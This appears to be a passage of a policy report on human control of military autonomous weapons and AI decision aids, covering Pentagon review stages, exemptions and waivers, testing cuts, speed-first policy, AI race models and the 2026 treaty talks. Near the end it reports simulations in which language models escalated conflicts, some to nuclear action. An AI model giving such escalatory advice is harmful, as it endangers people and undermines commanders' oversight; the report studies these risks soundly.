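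The hypothetical brigade could test for skill loss more directly. Each year its officers would judge 200 new images without the decision aid. The images would have known answers and be about as difficult as the previous year's. At 40 seconds an image, this takes a little over two hours. If the officers' combined accuracy fell from 90% to 80%, two yearly tests would have roughly a four-in-five chance of detecting the change. Once a year the headquarters could also switch off the aid for a day's exercise and count how many positions its staff could still find, check and pass to the guns. If they managed only a tenth of their usual number, the commander would know how much capacity the brigade would lose without the aid before an enemy forced it to work that way.

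## Who tests and reviews these systems, and with what resources

Someone would have to order the hypothetical brigade's yearly skill tests, pay for them and act on a bad result, and the same is true of every other check between development and use in combat. The United States publishes fuller rules than most countries on who carries out these checks, but it discloses much less about individual decisions.

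### From a design to the front line

The hypothetical drone that hunts air-defence vehicles counts as an autonomous weapon under the Pentagon's directive. Before the US Army could field it, the drone would have to pass ordinary tests, a legal check and two senior reviews.

| Stage | Who can hold the drone up | What they examine | Ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior review before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | The design, the test plans and a preliminary legal review | Exempt uses, or a waiver |
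| Developmental tests | The Army's programme office, overseen by the research and engineering office | Simulations and trials that look for design faults | None in the directive |
| Operational tests | The Army's test command, and for some programmes the Pentagon's test director | Trials with ordinary soldiers in realistic conditions | The director does not oversee every programme |
| Weapon review | Army lawyers, with the Pentagon's general counsel | Whether the intended use is lawful | None in the directive |
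| Senior review before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman | Test results, training, the interface and the final legal review | Exempt uses, or a waiver |
| Updates | The Army, and the test director where he has oversight | Whether critical safety features still work | A new senior review only if the change is substantial |

All three senior reviewers have to agree, so any one of them can stop the drone. Before the military fields it, they must verify that testers assessed it under realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that someone will monitor its surroundings for changes. They also check that developers can reprogram it quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. The Department of Defense gives them no deadline and no maximum failure rate. The evidence must be proportionate to the potential consequences of a mistake,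 so the reviewers can accept 80 test flights or insist on 3,000.

Lawyers reviewing a military drone depend on its testers. They have to decide whether soldiers can use it without attacking civilians indiscriminately, and they cannot learn that from a description of its software. If the drone was tested only in open desert, a favourable legal opinion is weak evidence that it can be used lawfully in villages.

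The directive counts any operational use as fielding, even if the weapon is a prototype, but it excludes tests, exercises and experiments. This distinction affects Project Agincourt, the effort to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, the project's leaders wrote in an October 2026 letter that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems the Pentagon expands and which it cuts. An autonomous weapon could enter the competitions and exercises without fielding approval, but it would need that approval before being used in combat, unless it was exempt or had a waiver. The letter gave no date for the start of operational testing.

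### Weapons that skip the senior review

The directive exempts four groups from senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected;
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if they fire only at materiel;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against materiel;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some jammers.

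Exempt weapons still need tests and a legal review. The exemptions are reasonable for a gun that shoots down incoming missiles, since a delay could leave a ship's crew undefended. But they also make it very important how a weapon is categorized. If the drone's crew had to mark each vehicle before launch, the Army could call the drone semi-autonomous and avoid both of the waived reviews.

The Army would be the first to judge which category a weapon belongs to. It has to document its reasons, but a working group of Pentagon officials advises on the category only when asked. Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous because crews follow procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the missile starts searching. A missile launched over a wider area could find other targets, so the directive forbids commanders to use a weapon outside its exempt category without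 specific approval.

In cases of urgent military need, any of the senior reviewers can ask the deputy defence secretary to waive the review, the meeting at which senior officials compare the evidence. The Army would still have to produce that evidence, because the waiver does not cover the separate requirements for testing and legal review.

Even a full review does not have to rule out any weapon. When the Pentagon released its current directive, Michael Horowitz, who ran the responsible policy office and co-authored the aircraft-identification experiment, said it did not prohibit the development of any particular weapon (Breaking Defense, 2023). The Pentagon does not publish a list of the weapons it has approved, refused or waived. Congress has required annual reports on approvals and deployments until 2029, but those go to its defence committees, so outsiders cannot tell how often the reviewers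 refuse.

### When an update makes a new weapon

The approvals cover only the version of the drone that officials reviewed. After a substantial change, the Army has to start the senior review again. The directive requires comparing the new version with the approved one, so a series of small changes should eventually count as substantial if someone keeps track of them.

That threshold is hard to set well. An army with 50 such weapons, each updated every four weeks, would produce 650 updates a year, or two to three every working day. Three of the Pentagon's busiest officials could not seriously examine them all. If the Army sends them only the updates it considers substantial, they depend on its judgement of which updates need review.

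Smaller changes still need testing. The directive asks testers to confirm that an update has not weakened critical safety features, using automated tools where feasible, and to look for new operating states (what the system is doing, such as searching, tracking or attacking). If an update allowed the drone to go straight from searching to attacking, the test director could order new operational trials of the whole system. But retraining the recognition software, the most common kind of update, might change which objects the drone attacks without changing the states or the routes between them. Testers who relied mainly on the list of states could miss this effect.

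The Pentagon also requires a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for safety or security, under an instruction in force since 8 September 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Teams must also record which models and important datasets they used, which would help an investigator trace a fault. A reviewer who receives too much code is likely to miss faults, for the same reasons that an officer with a long list of targets misses errors.

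### Half the staff at the test office

Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, partly because members doubted that the services would rigorously test weapons they wanted to buy. The director reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. By law, a major programme cannot move to full production until it has completed operational tests and the director has reported on them. The office was still warning about the training of Patriot crews a decade after the 2003 shootdowns.

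In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink from 94 people to 46, made up of 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader. He said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year.

The cut halved the staff who check from outside the services whether a test plan is hard enough and whether the results support the claims. The amount of testing did not fall by half, because the services and their contractors run most of the trials. If the list of programmes stayed the same, each remaining reviewer would have twice as many to follow. Some of the old work may have been redundant, but the Pentagon has not published the review in a form that lets outsiders judge.

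The office is also more likely to oversee expensive weapons. It covers major programmes automatically, but others only if the director chooses to get involved. At $2,000 each, 20,000 of the hypothetical drones would cost $40 million, far too little to count as a major programme. A small office might therefore overlook the drone even if it could kill many people by mistake.

The Senate bill would give an autonomy command authority over operational tests. This makes some sense, because the services already have their own test organisations, and testers who worked beside drone crews could try a new version within days. But the officer who most wanted the drone would also command the people who could fail it. The risk would be smaller if the test director kept the right to approve test plans and see the raw results. The bill's sponsors will have to start again if it does not pass before the new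 Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026) reports that Democrats will then control the defence committees, having won both chambers in November.

The Pentagon has few people to help programmes follow its AI guidelines. It authorised ten posts in its Responsible AI Division in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026, according to KJZZ's account of a Government Accountability Office (GAO) report. It thought it was unlikely to fill the other seven. The Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects, or over 100 for each person in the division. Six of the ten officials the GAO surveyed said their teams had identified risks in using their projects in operations, and four said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

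After a strike, control depends on people who can find out what went wrong. In May 2026, the inspector general confirmed losses in the Pentagon's civilian-harm work, which weaken this stage. Even with a perfect monitoring plan for the hypothetical drone, testers would still need people to tell them that it had hit a tractor.

### Speed as official policy

In an AI strategy dated 9 January 2026, Hegseth told officials to accept that moving too slowly carries more risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI whose behaviour does not fully match what people intend. He named testing and certification among the possible obstacles to speed, and set up a board that could waive requirements not set by law. He also wanted the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release.

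A general ranking of the risks of delay and error is not much help with a particular system. Waiting an extra month for software that summarises maintenance records does little harm, and so does a mistake in most of its summaries. For software that nominates targets, both delay and error can lead to deaths, and which risk is greater depends on the error rate. An official who treats the ranking as settled has little reason to ask testers for that rate.

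In NSPM-11, a memorandum of June 2026, President Trump argued for adopting military AI quickly to protect American troops and make attacks more precise. He blamed earlier administrations for bureaucracy that kept advanced tools from the forces, and for dependence on single suppliers. The memorandum also includes instructions that could help research on human control catch up. Agencies must give priority to research on making AI reliable and controllable. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard testing methods. Officials also had to plan an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

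Those instructions commit agencies to control research, but agencies can meet a deadline for submitting methods without validating them on any weapon. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. If a drone loses its radio link and then explodes, corrective action can apply only to later drones.

### Has the autonomy directive changed?

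The memorandum's 90-day deadline for updating the directive on autonomous weapons fell on 3 September 2026. Tan described the update as still pending on 24 July, and no reliable public report of a revised directive had appeared by early December. The 2023 text therefore remains the best guide to how these weapons are approved.

Officials may still have met the deadline. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex, and NDTV reports that the newest public version of the targeting doctrine dates from 2018. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so some members would know of any change before the public did.

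Lawyers and analysts disagree about how far the changes should go. A note for AI suppliers on Mondaq, a legal-information site, warned that the update could radically change the American approach. The most detailed proposal, in CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande, is to include software that directs other weapons in the definition of an autonomous weapon. They argue that a program assigning targets to a hundred simple drones makes the decision to strike, even if no drone could choose a target alone.

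The present focus on the weapon does leave out an important part of the attack, but the proposed wording would need more work. One sentence would cover software that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Another would cover any software agent whose actions can lead to a kill. The hypothetical decision aid falls outside the first version, because an officer approves each position, but inside the second. The second might also cover a program that tells trucks where to deliver shells. A rule that broad would send senior reviewers so many systems that they would have to approve most of them with little scrutiny.

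### Decision aids and the software pathway

Until the definition changes, the rules for buying software will apply to the decision aid. The Pentagon introduced its Software Acquisition Pathway in 2020 so that programmes could deliver a basic version early and improve it in short cycles. A programme office first writes plans for buying, testing, securing and supporting the software, then builds and releases one version after another.

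In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined whether the acquisition process works for AI. They followed two hypothetical programmes, one for AI and one for ordinary software, through the plans and decisions of the first phase of acquisition. At each point they asked whether official guidance gave explicit, partial or no support for what the programme needed.

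The pathway handled frequent releases and general cybersecurity well. Lugo and Davis found weaker guidance, or none, on the quality of training data, when to retrain a model and what to do if its performance drifts. Controls for human oversight are scattered across supplementary documents instead of being in the plans that every programme has to complete. Lugo and Davis list 20 relevant documents, three of which apply only to particular services.

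A programme manager has to write a test strategy for the decision aid, and will probably include its speed, security and accuracy. The strategy may omit a trial of how many bad nominations the officer catches unless the manager also finds and follows the right supplementary guidance. Lugo and Davis recommend a special route for AI within the pathway, with better prompts in the standard documents.

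The study shows what the rules call for, but real programmes may do better or worse, because a manager can test human supervision without being prompted or fill in a new section of a form with boilerplate. The Government Accountability Office's survey is consistent with the study's findings, since officials in the survey wanted more access to people who understood the guidelines.

### Counting delay as a risk

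On 28 September 2026 Hegseth signed a memo on weapons and other equipment for stopping drones. The Pentagon's announcement, reprinted in the St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, lists the memo's main rules. Approval authorities must treat delay as an operational risk. Lawyers should generally finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the necessary information. If an authority has not acted within 30 days, the person who asked for approval must notify the defence secretary's office.

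A corrected copy followed on 5 November. According to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), officials must record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and report it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which coordinates American defences against drones. The first version had sent completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's general counsel through a deputy responsible for unmanned systems. The corrected copy sends them through the task force's legal adviser instead and drops a line about that deputy's help in coordinating a fielding review. The Pentagon did not explain these changes, which leave the directive's own review requirements in place.

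The memo affects the senior review less than it may appear to, because many counter-drone systems are jammers, and a supervised gun that defends a base against uncrewed aircraft is already exempt from that review. The new rules speed up the remaining checks on law, safety, computer networks and radio frequencies.

Hegseth's main reason for speeding up counter-drone work is that unidentified drones have been flying over American bases, sometimes in what appear to be coordinated groups. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, cites a spokesperson who said the task force refused to let slow paperwork delay it while the threat develops quickly. Several of the measures are sensible even to someone worried mainly about errors. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that the services may not repeat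 a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates a new risk. They can issue temporary approvals when tests suggest a low or manageable risk. Under the memo, a purchase counts as successful only if operators can use the equipment lawfully and safely.

Delay can kill people. If drone attacks on a base in a war zone kill one person a month on average, a new interceptor that stops half the attacks would prevent an average of 0.5 deaths a month. If it also had a 1% chance each month of shooting down a friendly helicopter with four people aboard, it would cause an average of 0.04 deaths a month, so the commander should not wait. At a base near an American airport, the drones may only be taking photographs. If so, and if the interceptor had a 0.1% chance each month of hitting an airliner with 150 people aboard, it would cause an average of 0.15 deaths a month and prevent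 none.

According to ExecutiveGov's summary, commanders have to weigh the risks of both approving and refusing. But an official who refuses must sign an explanation and send it to the task force, while the published summaries list no similar requirement for one who approves too soon. Officials quickly learn that refusals bring questions from above. Requiring a short, signed estimate of the error rate with each approval would correct this imbalance without adding much delay, and the next base could use the estimate too.

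### Limits set by a supplier

Anthropic set limits from outside this approval path by refusing to lift its restrictions on fully autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. Those restrictions were incompatible with Hegseth's January strategy, in which he told officials to put terms allowing "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans for either use. They objected in principle to a company deciding which lawful operations the forces carried out, which they argued was a matter for the law and elected leaders. There is also a practical concern, because a headquarters that plans its work around a model needs to know that the supplier will not withdraw it mid-campaign.

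Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to fully autonomous weapons because current models are unreliable, but he did not oppose them in every circumstance. He supported partly autonomous weapons like those used in Ukraine. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make the systems more reliable, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

The developer and the Pentagon could each fairly claim knowledge the other lacked. The developer has usually seen its model fail in more ways than any customer has, but it cannot see classified operations and does not know what the enemy will do. The Pentagon can test the model in the setting where it will be used, if it has the testers and the time. A contract could have barred the model from choosing targets until it met a previously agreed standard in government tests. That would have left the final decision with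 the government and given both sides a reason to pay for the tests.

After a judge temporarily blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk in March, an appeals court upheld the blacklisting in September 2026, according to a headline carried with C4ISRNET's *A new performance evaluation metric, and long-range delivery drones* (2026). The court dispute was over what the government may do to a supplier, and the rulings do not show whether Anthropic's model could have chosen targets reliably.

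NSPM-11 made the government's position general by requiring agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year, including for testing. One policy is that no company may be able to disable a system the armed forces depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. The ban on unannounced changes should help research on human control, because earlier test results become unreliable when a supplier replaces a model without notice. Bondar and Mande go further and want the military to own the software that directs its weapons, so that a company executive cannot interrupt it.

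### The British approach

Britain's Ministry of Defence applies its AI rules to a wider range of systems. JSP 936, its November 2024 directive on dependable AI, covers AI throughout defence, so it would apply to the hypothetical decision aid as well as the drone. The main parts of the ministry have to appoint senior officers responsible for AI, who oversee how their organisations handle its risks. British officials have to rely more on their own assessment of the risk than American officials, who can use a one-page flow chart to find out whether a weapon needs three senior signatures.

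The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This wording is about as flexible as the US requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment". The British government has said that it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, but in December 2023 a House of Lords committee criticised it for having no working definition of an autonomous weapon. Without one, it is hard to tell which weapons the government has ruled out.

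Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires Britain to review new weapons. The United States has not ratified the protocol and reviews new weapons as a matter of policy. Neither government routinely publishes the results, so outsiders get no better view of the evidence in Britain than in the United States.

Britain's regulator for military flight safety, the Military Aviation Authority, is independent of the people who buy and fly the aircraft. Britain set it up in 2010, after an inquiry blamed years of poor safety management for a fire that killed 14 people aboard a Nimrod patrol aircraft over Afghanistan. The authority can ground unsafe aircraft, which would include large military drones. Its expertise is in airworthiness, and neither country has a comparably independent regulator for the choice of targets.

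### Comparing the money

Spending on autonomy has grown fast. CSIS reports that the Pentagon's Defense Autonomous Warfare Group began in late 2025 with a budget of $225 million, and that the request for fiscal 2027 was roughly $54 billion, or 240 times as much. Congress may provide less. Lugo and Davis give a figure of $13.4 billion for autonomy and AI across the whole department in fiscal 2026. They compare this with $1.8 billion for AI in 2025, but the 2025 figure covers only AI initiatives, so the increase is partly due to a change in what the Pentagon counted.

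The Pentagon publishes no total for assurance that can be compared with the $54 billion requested for autonomy. Most of the money for testing is in the budgets of individual weapons, and the test office's own budget also pays for work on ships and missiles with no autonomous functions. Dividing the $300 million saved at that office by the $54 billion would therefore not produce a meaningful figure.

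A fair comparison would use one system in one year. If the hypothetical drone's programme spent $30 million on development and $3 million on testing and training, Congress could ask for the same two figures a year later. If development spending rose to $60 million while testing and training stayed at $3 million, members would have good reason to ask which tests the programme had dropped.

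## Whether military rivals can afford to wait for control

Even an army with a generous testing budget might field a drone early if it expected its enemy to do the same. The argument is that control slows an army down, speed may decide battles, and neither side can see how careful the other is, so each assumes its rival is cutting corners and does the same.

How much speed an army loses depends on the kind of control. If an enemy gun moves three minutes after it fires, and the hypothetical brigade needs 100 seconds to locate it and land a shell, the officer can spend just under 80 seconds checking the target and the shell will still arrive in time. Delays before fielding are harder to make up for, because an army that tests each version for twenty weeks will usually be using older software than an enemy that tests for four.

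### A race between two armies

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built a small mathematical model of this kind of rivalry. It was meant for teams racing to build the first very powerful AI, but they wrote that it could apply to other races where finishing first brings a large advantage. In this example, two armies are racing to field a decisive autonomous weapon.

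- Each army has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and µ.
- It chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- Precautions slow it down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The army with the higher score wins the race.
- The winner's weapon works with probability *s*. With probability 1 − *s*, it causes a disaster.

An army values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, the army considers its rival's success as bad as a disaster.

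In this example, µ is 2, *e* is 1, army A has a capability of 1.2 and army B has 0.9. The last column gives the average over all the capabilities the armies could have had.

| What the armies know | A's safety level | B's safety level | Chance of disaster | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 0.6 | 0.45 | 40% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 42% |

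An army that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. If it cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to 54.9%, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall from 50% to 49.4%. Both armies therefore take full precautions.

If A knows only its own capability, its chance of winning is 1.2 − *s*. Its chance of winning without a disaster is *s*(1.2 − *s*), which is highest when *s* is 0.6. The same reasoning gives an *s* of 0.45 for B, so A wins, with a 40% chance of disaster.

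When both capabilities are known, B can see that it will lose if both armies are equally careful. It has nothing to lose by dropping every precaution, since it considers A's success as bad as a disaster. B's score is then 0.9, and A can maintain a safety level of only 0.3 if it is to stay ahead.

Knowledge of each other's capabilities raises the risk here because the armies are close. If A's capability were 1.8 and B's were 0.4, the same knowledge would cut the chance of disaster from 10% to zero, because A could take full precautions and still win. With these values of µ and *e*, knowledge adds more risk in close races than it removes in uneven ones, on average. With other values, it can lower the average risk. If µ is 1 and *e* is 0.5, the average risk is 56% when each army knows only its own capability and 42% when each knows both.

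More competitors make this race more dangerous. Using the original values, adding a third, equally hostile army raises the averages in the table to 33%, 50% and 53%.

"Information" in this model means knowledge of capabilities. The armies never observe each other's precautions, so the results do not show that inspecting a rival's safety work would be dangerous. Inspections could support an agreement to be careful, but only if each army would prefer its rival's success to a disaster.

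### Later models and an experiment

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the army with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, A's chance of winning is

*e*^(*m* × A's score) ÷ (*e*^(*m* × A's score) + *e*^(*m* × B's score))

where *e* is now the mathematical constant 2.718 and *m* measures how decisive a small lead is. If *m* is 1, a lead of 0.1 gives A a 52% chance. If *m* is 20, it gives 88%. Armies have little reason to cut corners when a lead hardly improves their chances. In one example with high enmity, knowing the rival's capability is more dangerous than not knowing it only when *m* is above about 6, where a lead of 0.1 gives a 65% chance.

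Secrecy can also drive a race. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately believed it was far behind. By 1961, when the Americans learned the truth, they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The United States had more than 1,000 by 1965. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose this case to illustrate their model, so it does not test the model, but it shows that bad information can be as dangerous as good information.

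It is unclear how decisive a lead in autonomous drones would be. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect small leads to matter more when a new technology builds on an existing one, as these drones do. But the winner of such a race gets a better drone, and the advantage may last only until the enemy copies the drone or builds new decoys. Both armies in Ukraine have drones that can lock on to a target, and neither has won the war with them.

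In a real drone war, the losing side's weapons can also cause harm. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this makes both sides less careful, because each bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit. If the winner and loser affect safety equally and enmity is complete, armies that know neither side's capability may take only half as many precautions.

The armies in these two models choose their precautions once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change how fast they advance at any time. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research, rises at a fixed rate, and there is no risk of disaster until the leading firm's capability passes it. The amount by which capability exceeds the threshold is like a control lag measured in capability instead of months.

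Suppose profits grow by 10% a year if both firms race and by 5% if both stay at the threshold. If racing carries a constant risk of disaster above about 5% a year, both firms would do better holding back together, but either might still be tempted to race alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the risk is low. At intermediate risk, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other, and at high risk, the firms do not both race.

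Faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. But if risk rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, firms may still race even when safety research advances almost as fast as they can. Better control research alone would therefore not be enough to stop a race.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their progress until they deploy it, because a firm can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This differs from the 2013 result because these firms can also use what they know about a rival to respond if it abandons restraint, while Armstrong's armies can use such knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up.

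Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to AI competition between the United States and China. Restraint is more attractive to armies than to firms in one respect, because both firms profit when both advance, but two armies that acquire equally good drones may end up no stronger relative to each other. However, armies also have a weaker reason for restraint, because their accidents are less damaging to them than the disaster in the model, which ruins both firms. A drone that hits a tractor does not stop either side from fighting.

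An army that has fallen behind does not necessarily take more risks. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a paper on technology races between states, a lagging state that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, avoids a risky technology until it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues describe related work in which a wider gap between rivals increases the risk when enmity is high, as it is between armies at war.

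Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a race. Their main analysis covers 338 people who played in pairs. In each round, players who chose "Safe" moved one step, while those who chose "Unsafe" moved one and a half steps and received a higher immediate payoff. Each unsafe choice raised the player's own chance of a setback if they won or tied, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each additional round.

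Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They found no significant difference, and players' attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. A later search of the data found that people were more likely to choose "Unsafe" after their opponent had done so. Falling behind also seemed to encourage unsafe play, but that result was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

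Patterns found after the planned tests fail need confirming in a new experiment, and the participants were not commanders. Still, many took risks that fell on themselves alone, even when the maximum risk was 90%. This is a reason to doubt that armies will be careful just because unreliable weapons would hurt them too.

### What unreliable weapons cost their owners

In the race models, precautions slow development, but much of the work that makes a weapon controllable also makes it more useful. Suppose an army launches 1,000 of the hypothetical drones a month at $2,000 each, and 100 crash or attack empty fields. The army loses $200,000 a month and leaves up to 100 targets standing. If better testing halved those failures, the army would save $100,000 a month and its soldiers would face fewer enemy guns.

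*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) extends this argument to countries. It argues that the United States may weaken itself against China if it lowers its safety thresholds to adopt AI faster, because adversaries could exploit flaws in the systems and poor performance could cause military mistakes. On this view, a careful army might win the race because its rival would keep having to withdraw or repair systems it had fielded.

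Friendly fire creates an even stronger incentive. If a drone kills three soldiers from the brigade that launched it, their commander will want to know why before launching another. Crews who distrust the drone may leave it in its box, in which case the army gains nothing from fielding it early. But even deaths on its own side may not make an army fix a problem quickly. The US Army, for example, was slow to improve Patriot training after 2003.

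An army's idea of reliability can also conflict with civilian safety. Suppose the drone encounters 100 air-defence vehicles and 100 tractors. It attacks 80 of the vehicles and one tractor on a cautious setting, and 95 vehicles and four tractors on a bolder one. A commander who counts destroyed vehicles would choose the bolder setting and reasonably call it more effective.

### Harms that fall on other people

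The army loses $2,000 whether its drone kills a farmer or crashes in an empty field. It also notices crashes more easily, because it knows how many drones failed to hit anything useful but may never hear about a farmer killed behind enemy lines. Without outside pressure, it has little financial reason to spend more on preventing such deaths than on preventing crashes.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models competing AI firms and separates the effect of the contest on their speed from the effect of externalities, which are harms that fall on others. The distinction matters for armies because ending their rivalry would not by itself make an army bear the harm it does to civilians.

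The law, allies and voters can penalize a government for some of the harm it does to civilians. An attack can lead to prosecutions, make suppliers withhold weapons, or turn local people into informants for the enemy. These pressures work best when people can find out what happened, so the Pentagon's reported delay of its Minab findings weakens them. They can also fail, as when Russia kept developing its V2U drone in combat despite civilian casualties.

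Escalation can harm both sides, so it is closer to the shared disaster in the race models. An autonomous drone might cross a border or destroy a radar that the enemy uses to watch for nuclear missiles. The unit that launched it could still record a successful mission, so the army's ordinary measures of reliability would not reveal the danger.

Language models in headquarters might also give escalatory advice. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 experiment in which Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, in charge of imaginary countries. All five escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and most took violent or nuclear action in rare cases. In 2025 another group reported similar behaviour in simulations with 12 newer models, and found that better reasoning did not remove the risk. All these models are now old, and no real country was at stake. The experiments are a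 reason for headquarters to test current models for this behaviour, but they do not show how often it would happen in a real crisis.

### The November 2026 treaty talks

Governments could reduce the pressure to race by accepting limits that also bind their rivals. The main forum for negotiating such limits on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols already restrict incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others.

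An expert group worked for three years on elements of an agreement. Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026* notes that the group had to do so "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be binding. By August 2026, more than 70 states had said they were ready to negotiate from the group's text, according to the international campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript of its chair's remarks to the committee preparing the review conference.

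The review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed starting negotiations on a binding agreement. Khaama Press, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this.

Russia held up the agenda on the first day of the UN talks by objecting to observers from the European Union and campaign groups, according to *Russia Blocks UN Agenda on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a summary by the news aggregator HeadTopics. The summary adds that the United States had proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding agreement. Diplomats quoted in Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report based on the Guardian's coverage, said Russia obstructed the talks deliberately, while the United States looked for a text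 everyone could accept.

Some countries' positions are unclear. Antena 3 lists European and NATO states, China and Iran among those that supported a new protocol or were open to one, but it also names Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey among the opponents of a binding law. HeadTopics' *Russia Blocks UN Killer Robots Treaty as Geneva Talks Collapse* reports that France was seeking support for a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions, which may explain part of the contradiction. China had abstained in October when 163 states at the UN General Assembly backed negotiations.

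The talks ended early on 21 November with a compromise. WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press story, reports that countries agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 without committing to binding rules. Under the new mandate, an expert group will develop the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, according to Anews. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted that the conference had not agreed to negotiate one immediately.

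Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, complained, "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy." Updated every four weeks, the hypothetical drone would go through 26 versions before the two-year mandate ended. A rule about where armies may use such weapons can outlast many updates, so the negotiators do not need to keep up with every version. But each year of use gives more armies a reason to protect weapons they already own.

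Any of the convention's 128 members can block a decision. According to Antena 3, the convention has produced no new weapons law in 30 years, and states went outside it to ban cluster munitions in 2008. States could negotiate a treaty faster outside the convention, but it would not bind countries that refused to join. If Russia refused, for example, Ukraine could not count on Russia to follow the treaty's rules.

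Governments have also tried voluntary principles. In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain. Reuters reported that 35 of them signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command and thorough testing. The United States and China did not sign. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said governments face a "prisoner's dilemma" because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do. The declaration does little to resolve that problem because it has no way to check whether signatories comply.

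### What a treaty might forbid

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot adequately predict and those that target people directly. Since 2021, it has suggested restricting the rest by limiting their targets, duration, area of operation and number of attacks. It also wants armies to keep these weapons away from civilians and supervise them closely enough to intervene. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) describes a similar proposal from Stop Killer Robots to ban weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control.

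A treaty banning unpredictable weapons would depend heavily on control research. If it did not state how much evidence of predictability an army needed, governments with very different testing standards could all claim to comply. Limits on a weapon's area and time of operation are easier to apply now because automatic monitors can enforce them, as long as the drone can determine its position.

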